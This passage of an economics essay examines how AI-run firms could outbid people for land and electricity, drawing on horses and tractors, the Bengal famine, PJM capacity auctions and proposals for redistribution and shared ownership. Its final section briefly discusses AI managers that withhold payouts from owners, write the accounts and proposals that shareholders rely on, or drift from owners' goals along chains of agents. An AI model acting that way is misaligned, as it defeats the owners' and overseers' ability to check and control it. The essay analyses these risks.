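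The difference is due to land's exponent being only 0.1, and firms can make up for most of the missing land with more labour and capital. The costs would be higher if machines needed particular sites, such as those near power stations. Energy might also be cheap to reserve, since today's use is about 2,500 watts per person, or 0.25% of Shulman's million watts.

Landowners would bear much of the cost of reserving land. If the law reserves the plot in the earlier example for growing food, AI-run firms can't bid for it, and its rent falls from 1,000 to what a person earning 200 can pay. The tenant can then eat, but the owner loses at least 800 a year. A government could instead tax rents and pay the tenant 800 in cash. Growing food on the plot would still mean losing 1,000 machine-hours of production, but the tenant could choose to buy greenhouse food instead and keep the money left over.

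Song finds that recipients do at least as well with cash as with goods of the same cost, but that providing the goods directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of them. Cash payments also have to rise with rents. If firms' bids for the plot rise to 5,000, the tenant needs 4,800 a year instead of 800, while reserved land still produces the same food.

A reservation works only if people can't sell it piece by piece to the highest bidder, which is why Korinek's version restricts their property rights. That restriction can hurt the people it protects. Suppose someone could lease out their reserved plot for 1,000 a year and buy food from a greenhouse for 300. Forbidding the lease costs them 700 a year. Song finds a similar problem with giving everyone equal points that can be spent only on land. The points make access more equal, but they prevent exchanges that would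 benefit both sides.

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by steering technology towards machines that use resources people don't need. For example, they could subsidise data centres in orbit, which would help to meet Korinek's condition that machines have no use for the resources used to produce human goods. But governments might end up paying for expensive projects that never become competitive.

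Any of these rules would also have to survive competition between countries. Shulman expects strict limits on construction to fail, because if the United States refused to build, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow construction and multiply its income a hundredfold. Other governments would then face pressure to follow, partly for military reasons. This is a strong objection to a limit that cuts a country's potential output by 87%, but a much weaker one to reserving a tenth of the land, since a country that gave up 1% of its output could still keep pace with its rivals.

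## What past and present competition for resources shows

People and animals have lost resources before to competitors with more buying power. Engines took over the work of American horses in the early twentieth century. In Bengal in 1943, labourers starved when their wages no longer bought enough rice. Data centres are now raising the cost of electricity for millions of American households. These cases show that markets can move necessities away from people whose incomes fall, and that public rules often determine whether this happens, though none of the cases is much like a fully automated economy.

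### Horses and engines

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). The number of horses outside farms fell even faster, from about 3.5 million in 1910 to 380,000 by 1925.

Keeping a horse took land and time. A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, so a farmer who replaced six horses with a tractor could sell the crops from another 18 acres. In 1915 horses and mules ate the output of 93 million acres, more than a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres. Farmers spent 792 million hours looking after them in 1944 and 109 million in 1960.

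*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* attributes the horses' decline to a shortage of urban land for stables and of people's time to care for them. Food mattered less because it was getting cheaper. The farm figures support this, since tractors freed land that had grown horse feed, and Olmstead and Rhode think this almost surely lowered crop prices. Horses disappeared even though feeding them was probably getting cheaper, because tractors could do their work for even less.

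Horses owned no land, and landowners had better uses for the land that had fed them, mostly crops for people and pasture for cattle. Korinek's condition that machines should have no use for the resources people need would therefore not have saved the horses.

Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules, partly because many tractors could plow a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn. Horses had a comparative advantage in jobs like weeding until general-purpose tractors, first sold in 1924, became common.

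Horses are still a poor model for people. Horses can't own land, buy shares in a tractor company or vote. They also can't trade among themselves, as people could in a no-AI zone, and their owners decide whether they breed.

Farm workers are a better comparison, because tractors replaced their labor too. By 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year, equivalent to about 1.7 million workers. Many people left farming for other jobs. Those who stayed could vote, and Olmstead and Rhode say that low crop prices added to the pressure for government farm programs. AGI would make it much harder to move to another job, but people could still vote.

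The number of horses in the United States had recovered to 5.3 million by 1999, with almost all of them kept for recreation. People might similarly earn a living from customers who prefer human company, as Imas expects, but the horses' recovery depended entirely on what their owners enjoyed.

### Starving when there is food to buy

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a shortage of food was not the main cause. He calculated that Bengal had about 5% less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, but 13% more than in 1941, when there was no famine.

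The price of rice had risen far faster than wages. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 37 kg) cost 13 to 14 rupees in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. A labourer whose wage had not changed could buy little more than a third as much rice. Wartime spending had raised other people's incomes, and traders held back stocks because they expected prices to rise further. Many workers in Calcutta's war industries could buy subsidised rice, but labourers in the countryside could not.

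Sen compared two groups of poor farm workers. Sharecroppers received part of the crop, while most hired labourers received money. Far more of the labourers became destitute, which shows the danger of relying on fixed cash payments when prices rise. Fishermen and craftsmen suffered too, because their customers cut back on other purchases to pay for rice.

Later researchers disputed Sen's figures. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had badly underestimated the shortage. Mark Tauger (2003) pointed out that official harvest estimates were unreliable, and that a fungus called brown spot had severely damaged rice grown at research stations in 1942. Cormac Ó Gráda also concludes that food was short, but blames the authorities for putting the war ahead of relief. In 2019 Vimal Mishra and colleagues found that drought had not caused the famine. That doesn't rule out a shortage, because brown spot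 does well in wet weather.

The critics are probably right that the harvest was worse than Sen believed. If so, sharing the available food more equally might not have been enough, and Bengal needed more imports. But a bad harvest doesn't explain why labourers starved while workers with subsidised rice mostly survived.

AI-run firms that took over farmland could cause both problems at once. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* cites a famine in India in the late 1800s that cash crops are thought to have made worse, which is a closer precedent for this than the Bengal famine.

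A government can prevent a famine even after a terrible harvest. When drought hit the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed people on public works such as roads and wells, almost five million of them at the peak. The economist Jean Drèze describes how their wages let them buy food and traders brought in grain to sell. Sen later observed that no functioning democracy had ever had a major famine, and argued that governments facing elections and a free press have strong reasons to act.

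### Data centres and electricity prices

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory previously estimated that data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. Its latest report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), expects their share to reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Longer forecasts change quickly. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that a research firm raised its forecast for 2035 by 83% in about seven months, to 194 gigawatts.

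The effect on prices has been clearest in the region run by PJM, a grid operator that serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC (PJM, 2026). PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results below. Prices are per megawatt of capacity per day, and the reserve is the capacity left over at the busiest time of the year.

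| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve PJM wanted | Reserve PJM obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $270 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | $329 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

Suppose a household's share of the required capacity is 2 kilowatts. That share would cost $21 a year at the 2024 price and $237 at the 2028 price, even if the household used no more electricity than before.

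A little extra demand can have this effect because every plant in the auction receives the same price. Once the cheap plants are in use, more demand raises the price of all the capacity, including what households were already buying. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that for the 2026 delivery year, large new users such as data centres added only 0.7% to the capacity bought but 82% to its total cost. Most of the extra money went to the owners of existing power plants, who are in the same position as landowners when AI-run firms bid for land.

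High prices should attract new plants, but this takes time. According to Lahvis and colleagues, a data centre can open in two to three years, while new gas plants in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years just to get a connection agreement. By early 2026 some estimates put the cost of a new gas plant at about $3,000 per kilowatt, more than double the cost of plants due to open that year or the next. The July 2026 auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded generation, while PJM was 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed. Electricity capacity therefore behaves like a fixed resource for now, though companies can build more in the long run.

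PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, estimates how much the capacity auctions would have cost without data centres. He attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to them, or 38%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46%. Some of this pays for capacity for planned data centres that companies may never build, because PJM buys capacity in advance based on forecasts.

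Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute that data centres are the main cause. In *Full of Cold Air*, they blame the design of PJM's auctions and errors in its model of supply and demand, and estimate that these flaws will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on data centres and the grid. Their argument has some support, because PJM changed how it measures plants' reliable capacity just before the first big jump in price, and this reduced the supply on offer. But both explanations can be true, since a badly designed auction can turn a modest increase in demand into a very large increase in price.

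Average household electricity bills in New Jersey also rose by 17% to 20% in 2025. Data centres caused only part of that increase, because capacity made up 15.8% of PJM's wholesale power costs that year (up from 6.5% in 2024). In *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026), Howland reports that wholesale costs totalled $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier. Data centres' 9% share was about $5 billion, while the total rose by about $18 billion. If the 9% includes everything that data centres added, most of the rise had other causes.

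These households are paying more for electricity, but AI-run firms aren't yet outbidding them, because people run the companies that own the data centres. Data centres also do a lot of work besides AI, and many of the customers who pay more for power use the data centres' services. Still, someone who doesn't use AI and owns no shares in power plants pays the higher price and gets nothing in return.

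### When new customers lower bills

New demand can also make electricity cheaper. Much of a utility's spending goes on wires and power plants that cost about the same however much electricity people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the fixed costs stay the same, that charge can fall to about 8.3 cents.

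| Extra fixed costs a year | Total fixed costs | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1.05 billion | 8.8 cents |
| $200 million | $1.20 billion | 10 cents |
| $400 million | $1.40 billion | 11.7 cents |

A data centre can lower everyone's rates if the utility has spare capacity, because it helps to pay for that capacity. Rates rise if the utility needs expensive new plants and lines, unless the data centre covers the extra cost.

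Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found evidence of such savings in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025). Between 2019 and 2024, average prices tended to rise less, after inflation, in states where demand grew faster. This is good evidence that growing demand doesn't have to raise bills. But many utilities had spare capacity during this period, as PJM did in 2024, so the finding may not apply to a region that is running short.

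Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's research commission, found that data centres were paying their share of costs under existing rates. But it projected that their rapid growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation, because the state would need so much new generation and transmission.

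### Land and water

Data centres need very little land compared with horses. At a generous 1,000 acres per gigawatt, the 194 gigawatts of data centres in the 2035 forecast would take up about 200,000 acres. Solar farms supplying all their electricity would cover about 5.4 million acres, assuming seven acres per megawatt and panels running at a quarter of their maximum output on average. That is about 6% of the cropland that fed horses and mules in 1915.

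Local competition can be much fiercer, because data centres need to be near power lines and fast internet connections. In 2025 Loudoun County in northern Virginia stopped approving data centres automatically in areas zoned for them, so elected officials now have to consider each proposal.

Water use is small nationally too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply. Power plants used over ten times as much water to generate the data centres' electricity. The Virginia study found that most data centres there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Heavy users can be a serious problem for a small town in a dry region.

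The Colorado River is a bigger and older example. Farms get most of its water through legal rights rather than by outbidding cities. Western states generally give priority to whoever started using the water first, and many farms have older rights than the cities do. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* instead treats the river as a case in which market forces give water to agribusiness and leave some households short. Some cities pay farmers to leave fields unplanted so that the cities can use the water. The buyers with more money therefore have to pay the people who hold the rights, much as an AI-run firm would have to pay someone who owned a plot of land.

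### Who pays is a political choice

PJM limited prices in its July 2026 auction under an agreement negotiated with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. When PJM simulated the auction without the limit, the price was $555 instead of $325, and customers paid an extra $13.3 billion. The household in the earlier example would have paid $405 a year instead of $237. The higher price would have secured only 77 more megawatts, an increase of less than 0.1%.

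PJM warns that low prices can discourage investment, and the simulation can't show which plants companies might have built if they had expected years of higher prices. Lahvis and colleagues still support the price cap as a temporary measure, because delays in permits and equipment currently prevent high prices from producing much new supply.

A cap also leaves households sharing the cost of data centres. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises due to data centres. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Data centres' demand would then no longer raise the price households pay for capacity, and households would no longer pay for capacity that data centres turned out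 not to need.

Ohio has approved a simpler rule for AEP Ohio, one of its largest utilities. Since 2025, large new data centres served by the utility have had to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less. This discourages developers from reserving power for speculative projects and leaving other customers to pay for the equipment.

PJM has proposed that large new users either bring additional capacity or accept less reliable service. In a shortage, data centres that chose the second option would lose power before households did. This would give people a prior claim on electricity, as Korinek's "human reservation" would give them a claim on land. It wouldn't fully protect their bills, though. Lahvis and colleagues expect these data centres would still make supplies tight more often and raise the average price of energy.

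These protections depend on pressure from voters. Electricity prices have become a major political issue in PJM's states, and New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, made affordable electricity the subject of her first executive order. New Jersey has since passed a law to control the costs of data centres. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that PJM has proposed a special auction to cover its shortfall, but says the auction's success depends on states protecting ordinary customers from the cost.

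The argument over who should pay continues. In November 2026 consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

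## Who owns the land and the firms

A rise in land rents, like the rise in PJM's capacity prices, takes money from people who use more than they own and gives it to people who own more than they use. If nobody moves, each person's income changes by

rise in rent × (land owned − land used)

Suppose six people live on six identical plots. A landlord owns five of them and lives on one, a second person owns the plot they live on, and the other four are tenants. If the rent of a plot rises from $10,000 to $30,000 a year, each tenant loses $20,000 a year, the landlord gains $80,000, and the owner-occupier's income stays the same. If AI-run firms then outbid two tenants for their plots at the new rent, the firms pay the landlord $60,000 a year. The six people together now have $60,000 a year more than at the start, but two of them have nowhere to live.

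### What people own now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The table shows how $10,000 of dividends would be split among 100 households that owned shares in the same proportions as Americans did in 2023.

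| Households | Part of all shares they own | Dividends for each household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54% | $5,400 |
| Next 9 | 39% | $433 |
| Next 40 | 6% | $15 |
| Poorest 50 | 1% | $2 |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Start-ups, which may gain most from AI, have even fewer owners than public companies, because ordinary savers usually can't buy shares in them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

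The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Owning a home protects them from higher rent on that one plot, but most homes sit on very little land. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of that price is for the building or for being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy. A homeowner with a fifth of an acre also depends on farmland elsewhere, since the world has about half an acre of cropland per person. A rise in farm rents would therefore still cost them money, by the formula above.

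Ownership is even more uneven worldwide. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76% of all wealth and the poorest half owned 2%. Homes are an exception in some fairly poor countries. More than nine in ten Romanians live in a home their household owns, compared with about half of Germans. Ownership of farmland is harder to measure because records usually show who farms the land, not who owns it. Sarah Lowder and colleagues found in 2021 that 84% of the world's farms are smaller than two hectares (five acres) and cover about 12% of farmland, while the largest 1% of farms cover more than 70%.

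Most of these figures leave out state pensions, which are also a claim on future output. For many people who own no shares or land, a state pension is their most valuable asset.

### Efficient markets in which people starve

Under the first welfare theorem, a market outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can set prices alone and harms such as pollution have a price. Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. If one hungry passenger in a lifeboat owns all ten loaves, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because feeding anyone else would leave that passenger with less.

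By the second theorem, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, including those in which everybody eats, if the government first redistributes what people own and some technical conditions hold. Together, the theorems imply that a market can use resources efficiently however ownership is distributed, but how well each person lives depends on that distribution.

The usual proofs assume that everyone could survive without trade, which rules out starvation. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped that assumption and showed that both theorems still hold, with minor changes. Starvation therefore doesn't show that a market has failed in the economist's sense.

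Their main example is a farming economy that uses land and labour in fixed proportions. In the invented numbers below, a ration is the food one person needs for a year, and growing it takes one acre and half a year's work. There are 100 people and 120 acres, which is enough land to feed everyone. Fifty people own 2.4 acres each, and the other fifty own nothing.

Farming all the land takes only 60 full-time workers. Because there are more workers than jobs, competition pushes pay down to one ration, the least a worker can live on. The fifty owners and ten of the landless have work, and the other forty landless people starve.

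| | Each owner gets | The landless get | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the farm work | 2.2 rations | 1 ration each for 10 people | 40 |
| Machines do the farm work for nothing | 2.4 rations | nothing | 50 |
| The government shares out the land equally | 1.2 rations | 1.2 rations each | 0 |
| The government taxes rent at 83% and pays everyone the same amount | 1.4 rations | 1 ration each | 0 |

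All four outcomes are Pareto efficient. The row with machines adds AI to Coles and Hammond's example, and it is the worst for the landless because their work is now worth nothing. Higher yields wouldn't help them. If every acre grew ten times as much, the owners would have 24 rations each, and the landless would still have nothing to pay with. Real owners would want something other than food long before they had that much, and might pay people to provide it, as Imas expects.

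Coles and Hammond also prove that no group could leave such a market and make all its members better off using only what they own. For example, landless people who formed a no-AI zone would have no land to farm.

Subsidised food saves nobody in the example, because the land still grows 120 rations and needs only 60 workers. The subsidy raises the price farmers receive, which raises wages and rents, but the taxes that fund the subsidy take the increase away. This result depends on the fixed proportions. With more flexible farming methods, taxes could change how many workers farmers employ per acre.

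In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz point out that everyone would share the gains from progress if they could buy insurance before anyone knew what inventors would come up with. A lorry driver, for example, could have insured against driverless lorries decades ago. Nobody sold such a policy, so they conclude that making everyone better off generally requires redistribution.

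### How human wealth can grow and still fall behind

What people own today may buy less land later. Suppose some AI-run firms own themselves, with no human shareholders, and keep everything they earn. These firms and the human population start with equal wealth, and both earn 20% a year on it. The firms reinvest all of their returns, while people consume a quarter of theirs, so people's wealth grows by 15% a year.

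| Years | Human wealth | Firms' wealth | Human wealth as a percentage of firms' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 61% |
| 20 | 20 | 55 | 37% |
| 30 | 90 | 403 | 22% |

The table assumes that returns compound continuously. If they compounded once a year, human wealth would grow 66-fold and the ratio would fall to 28%. In general, the ratio after t years is

e^(−c × r × t)

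where r is the return and c is the part of it that people consume.

If cookers cost the same as before, people can afford 90 times as many. The firms' greater wealth does people no harm here, because factories can make enough cookers for both. But nobody can make more land that way. If all buyers spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, its price rises in proportion to total wealth, to 247 times its starting level. People could afford half of the land at the start, but only 18% of it after 30 years.

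This affects people who have to bid for land, but someone who buys a plot at the start and keeps it still has the whole plot 30 years later. People could also save more. If they consumed a tenth of their return instead of a quarter, the ratio would fall to 55% instead of 22%. They would consume less than half as much at first, but almost as much by year 30. Saving more is easy for people with large fortunes but impossible for someone who needs the whole return to live on.

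The example also depends on who owns the firms. If people held all the shares, the firms' reinvested profits would add to human wealth, and no such gap would open between people and firms.

### What part of the land people would use

Song gives a formula for how ownership and other wealth combine to decide who uses a fixed resource. Applied to land, a group's share of its use is

(1 − d) × share of other purchasing power + d × share of ownership

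"Other purchasing power" is what people have left after buying automated goods, not counting their rent from land. The weight d is the share of their remaining budget, including that rent, that they spend on using land.

Suppose d is one half, so people spend half their purchasing power on land, and their purchasing power from sources other than rent totals $100. Total rent is then also $100. A group with 1% of the non-rent purchasing power and 50% of the land has $1 plus $50 in rent. It spends half of this $51 on land, which gets it the use of 25.5% of it. If the group owned no land, it would get the use of only 0.5%.

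Even if the group's other wealth became negligible compared with everyone else's, it would still use a quarter of the land because it owns half. It would choose to lease out the rest and spend the money on other things. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same group would use only 5.9% of the land, again because it would prefer the income from leasing.

The formula assumes that markets are competitive and that everyone gives land the same weight. A firm that needs land for machines might give it much more weight than a family does, which would leave people with less land to use. Song tested the formula only in simulations.

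Oddly, it also implies that land reform can make land use less equal. Suppose one person has 80% of the other purchasing power and 20% of the land, while a second person has the reverse. If land and other purchasing power carry equal weight, each person uses half of the land. If a government then divides the land equally, the first person's use rises to 65% and the second's falls to 35%. Farmers who own land but have little money could lose out in this way. In most places, though, the same people tend to have more of both, so dividing the land equally would narrow the gap.

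### Will a few people end up owning nearly everything?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this hasn't been true in the past but will be in the future. Until now, the extra machines funded by the savings of the rich have needed workers, which raised wages and lowered the return on machines. This partly limited the concentration of wealth, but it would no longer happen if machines could work without people, like the driverless lorries.

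Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone then faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some families saved more than others or had access to better investments, their share would keep growing. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, because there would be no well-paid work.

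Trammell and Patel also doubt that natural resources could make up for the factory exports that poor countries might lose. Resources bring in only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own around half of South Africa's resources.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise substantially but doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. For that to happen, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people or capital must accumulate forever. Investors will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover wear and tear and to reward them for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. Rapid progress makes continued accumulation harder because new chips soon make last year's obsolete. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60% or 70%. If it did, taxing capital would leave each worker with less equipment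 and lower pay.

This argument is good for the transition, when firms still need workers, but much weaker for a fully automated economy, which doesn't need them. Albrecht also mentions that land could stop capital from accumulating. That would limit the fortunes of people who own machines, but the income would go to landowners instead, and people who own neither machines nor land would be no better off.

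In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists debating AI often leave their main assumptions unstated. *Capital in the 22nd Century* mostly takes for granted that people will still own the capital.

The essay is also about inequality rather than poverty, and it allows that wages might be very high in absolute terms even when labour's share of income is close to zero.

### How much redistribution would be enough?

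In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok works out how large a payment would keep workers as a group on the path they would have followed without AI. He assumes that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year per person and workers would receive 60% of output. After ten years, the payment they need, as a share of GDP, is

60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))^10 − labour share

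where g is growth with AI.

| Scenario | Growth a year | Labour share after ten years | Payment needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces some workers but adds little to output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

In the last scenario, workers' share of output falls by more than half, but output grows so much that the payment needed is only about the size of America's Social Security pensions.

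Tabarrok's formula also applies to an economy in which people earn nothing. They would need 28% of GDP if it grew by 10% a year, and about 5% if it grew by 30% a year. A society that automated everything but grew slowly would find it by far the hardest to meet this need.

These figures cover workers as a group and use the general price level. A tenant whose rent has risen much faster than other prices would need more than the formula implies, and a homeowner would need less.

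Governments could provide part of the compensation by cutting taxes on wages and taxing consumption instead. Tabarrok calculates that when workers receive 45% of income, each dollar of tax shifted this way leaves them 55 cents better off. This would help an accountant whose pay has fallen, but someone with no wages would gain nothing from the wage tax cut and would have to pay the consumption tax.

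Tabarrok argues that governments can pay out large sums, citing American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's payment of roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery. But Britain paid the slaveowners, not the people they had enslaved, so its example also shows that a large payout can go to people other than those who were harmed.

### Sharing the income or the ownership

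In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. With a basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and people influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A public fund owns shares on everyone's behalf, while universal basic capital gives each person their own shares. The table adds a tax on land rent.

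| | What people receive | If firms move abroad | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Tax revenue may fall | A government can cut it |
| Rent tax, shared equally | Cash that rises with rents | The land stays | It can't raise more than the total rent |
| Public fund | Dividends or public services | Dividends continue | Politicians control the money |
| Shares for everyone | Dividends and votes | Dividends continue | People may sell their shares |

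Cash lets people buy what they want, including shares, but it depends on the government collecting taxes, which could become harder. Suppose investors have equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If they earn 5% a year and put all new investment in the other country, it will have twice as much capital as the first in about a decade. At 100% a year, this takes one year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a tax on capital would need agreement between countries, and that rapid growth would make agreement harder to reach.

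The choice of tax also depends on who uses most of the output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that taxes on wages may bring in less just when the need for redistribution is greatest. They favour relying on consumption taxes at first, then taxing AI systems. Dilution might make the second step necessary, since a self-owned firm that reinvests everything would never pay a tax on human consumption.

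Landowners can't move their land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. Trammell and Patel object that a land tax could raise only about 5% of income in the near future, too little to stop wealth inequality from growing. They are right about inequality, but the tax could still help tenants afford land. If a government collected all land rent and divided it equally, each person's payment would always cover the rent of an equal share of the land, however much AI-run firms bid. The cost would fall on current owners, including retired people who have put their savings into a house.

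Ordinary cash payments give tenants less protection. In Song's model, a transfer raises the price of land if the recipients would spend more of the money on land than the people who paid it. Part of a payment to tenants could then go to their landlords.

Public funds already exist on a small scale. Alaska's fund, which grew out of oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The state's legislature sets the amount and has often spent more of the money on other things. Norway's much larger fund helps pay for public services instead. A fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't reach, and it collects dividends wherever those companies operate.

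Giving people their own shares avoids relying on politicians but adds other risks. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply for cash or put them into funds that collapsed. A ban on selling would prevent such sales, but it would also stop someone from selling shares to pay for an operation. Trammell and Ho consider giving people switches that could turn off the machines they own, much as workers can go on strike, but they acknowledge that this could be very dangerous if done badly.

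They don't think basic income is bound to fail. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and could continue to do so. But today's pensioners have working children who vote and expect pensions of their own, so their situation is only a partial guide to a society in which almost nobody works.

Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare a wider range of policies. *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses eleven for their effects on welfare and democratic power, their practicality, and whether they would work in several futures. A related research paper of the same name assesses 24 and recommends building on a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes with a payment that shrinks as people earn more. With a guarantee of $20,000 that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would receive $15,000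 on top of their earnings. A negative income tax suits a period when some people have lost their jobs and others haven't. The ranking came from an automated evaluation, not from trials of the policies.

In a fully automated economy, a fund would also have to choose what to own. If it holds stock and pays out a quarter of its return while other owners reinvest everything, its share of total wealth shrinks. A fund that holds land and never sells keeps the same share of the land. Singapore comes closest to this use of land. The state owns most of the country's land, and about four-fifths of residents live in public housing, mostly in flats they have bought on 99-year leases.

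## Whether AI-run firms would keep working for their owners

Shares make people better off only if companies pay their shareholders. Companies run by people sometimes don't, which is one reason shareholders can vote, read audited accounts and replace the managers. Shareholders could still do all this if AI ran the company, but these powers might protect them much less if AI also wrote the accounts and told them how to vote.

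### Profits that stay in the firm

A firm that pays no dividends can still be working for its owners. Suppose a firm worth $100 earns 20% a year. If it reinvests everything, it is worth $619 after ten years. If it pays out a quarter of its profits, it is worth $405, and its owner has received $102 in dividends. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company long run by Warren Buffett, last paid a dividend in 1967. Its shareholders still got rich because other people were eager to buy their shares.

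People can't all get money from a firm by selling its shares to each other. If a retired teacher sells a nurse a share for $619, the teacher has $619 more to spend on groceries, but that money comes from the nurse. People as a group get nothing from the firm until it pays a dividend, buys back shares or pays tax.

A high share price is therefore a poor substitute for actual payments to shareholders. *Ascended Economy?* half-jokingly imagines AI-run companies taking over the stock market, setting every share price to infinity and never doing anything again. Their shareholders would be infinitely rich on paper, but the companies would pay them nothing.

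An owner may also be unable to tell good investment from waste. A firm that spends all its profits on a factory due to open in 15 years pays its owners nothing today, whether or not the factory is a good investment. Human shareholders face this problem already, but they can question a chief executive whose reasoning they can more or less follow. An AI manager might base the decision on millions of calculations and give shareholders only a two-page summary.

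Several AI systems may also stand between a person and the firm. An AI adviser could choose a fund, and the fund's AI manager could vote for a board that relies on another AI. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, measures the gap between what the last system in such a chain aims for and what is good for the person at the start. That gap is the sum of the changes made at each link.

Suppose an owner wants a firm to pay out 50% of its profits, and each of ten links lowers the target by two percentage points. The firm will pay out 30%. If each link were as likely to raise the target as to lower it, the errors would mostly cancel, and the payout would typically miss 50% by only about six points. But the errors may well favour growth. Human fund managers usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they earn more when it stays invested, and AI managers could have the same incentive.

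AI already plays a part in shareholder votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside proxy advisers, which recommend how to vote, and use its own AI tool for votes at American companies. This needn't weaken shareholders, and might help them if the tool reads proposals more carefully than a busy analyst. But the tool would be a much weaker check if the same AI model had written the proposals.

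### Whether the fastest growers take over

Suppose one firm in a hundred never pays its owners, while the others pay out a quarter of their profits. If all the firms start at the same size and earn 20% a year, the ones that never pay will own half of all business wealth after about 108 years. If they earn 100% a year, it will take about 34 years. People's share of wealth shrinks in the same way when self-owned firms save more than people do.

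Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AI systems with undesirable traits. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that natural selection doesn't always produce selfish creatures. Dogs, for example, evolved under selection by people, who chose friendly ones to breed. Companies could likewise favour obedient AI systems when choosing which ones to keep using.

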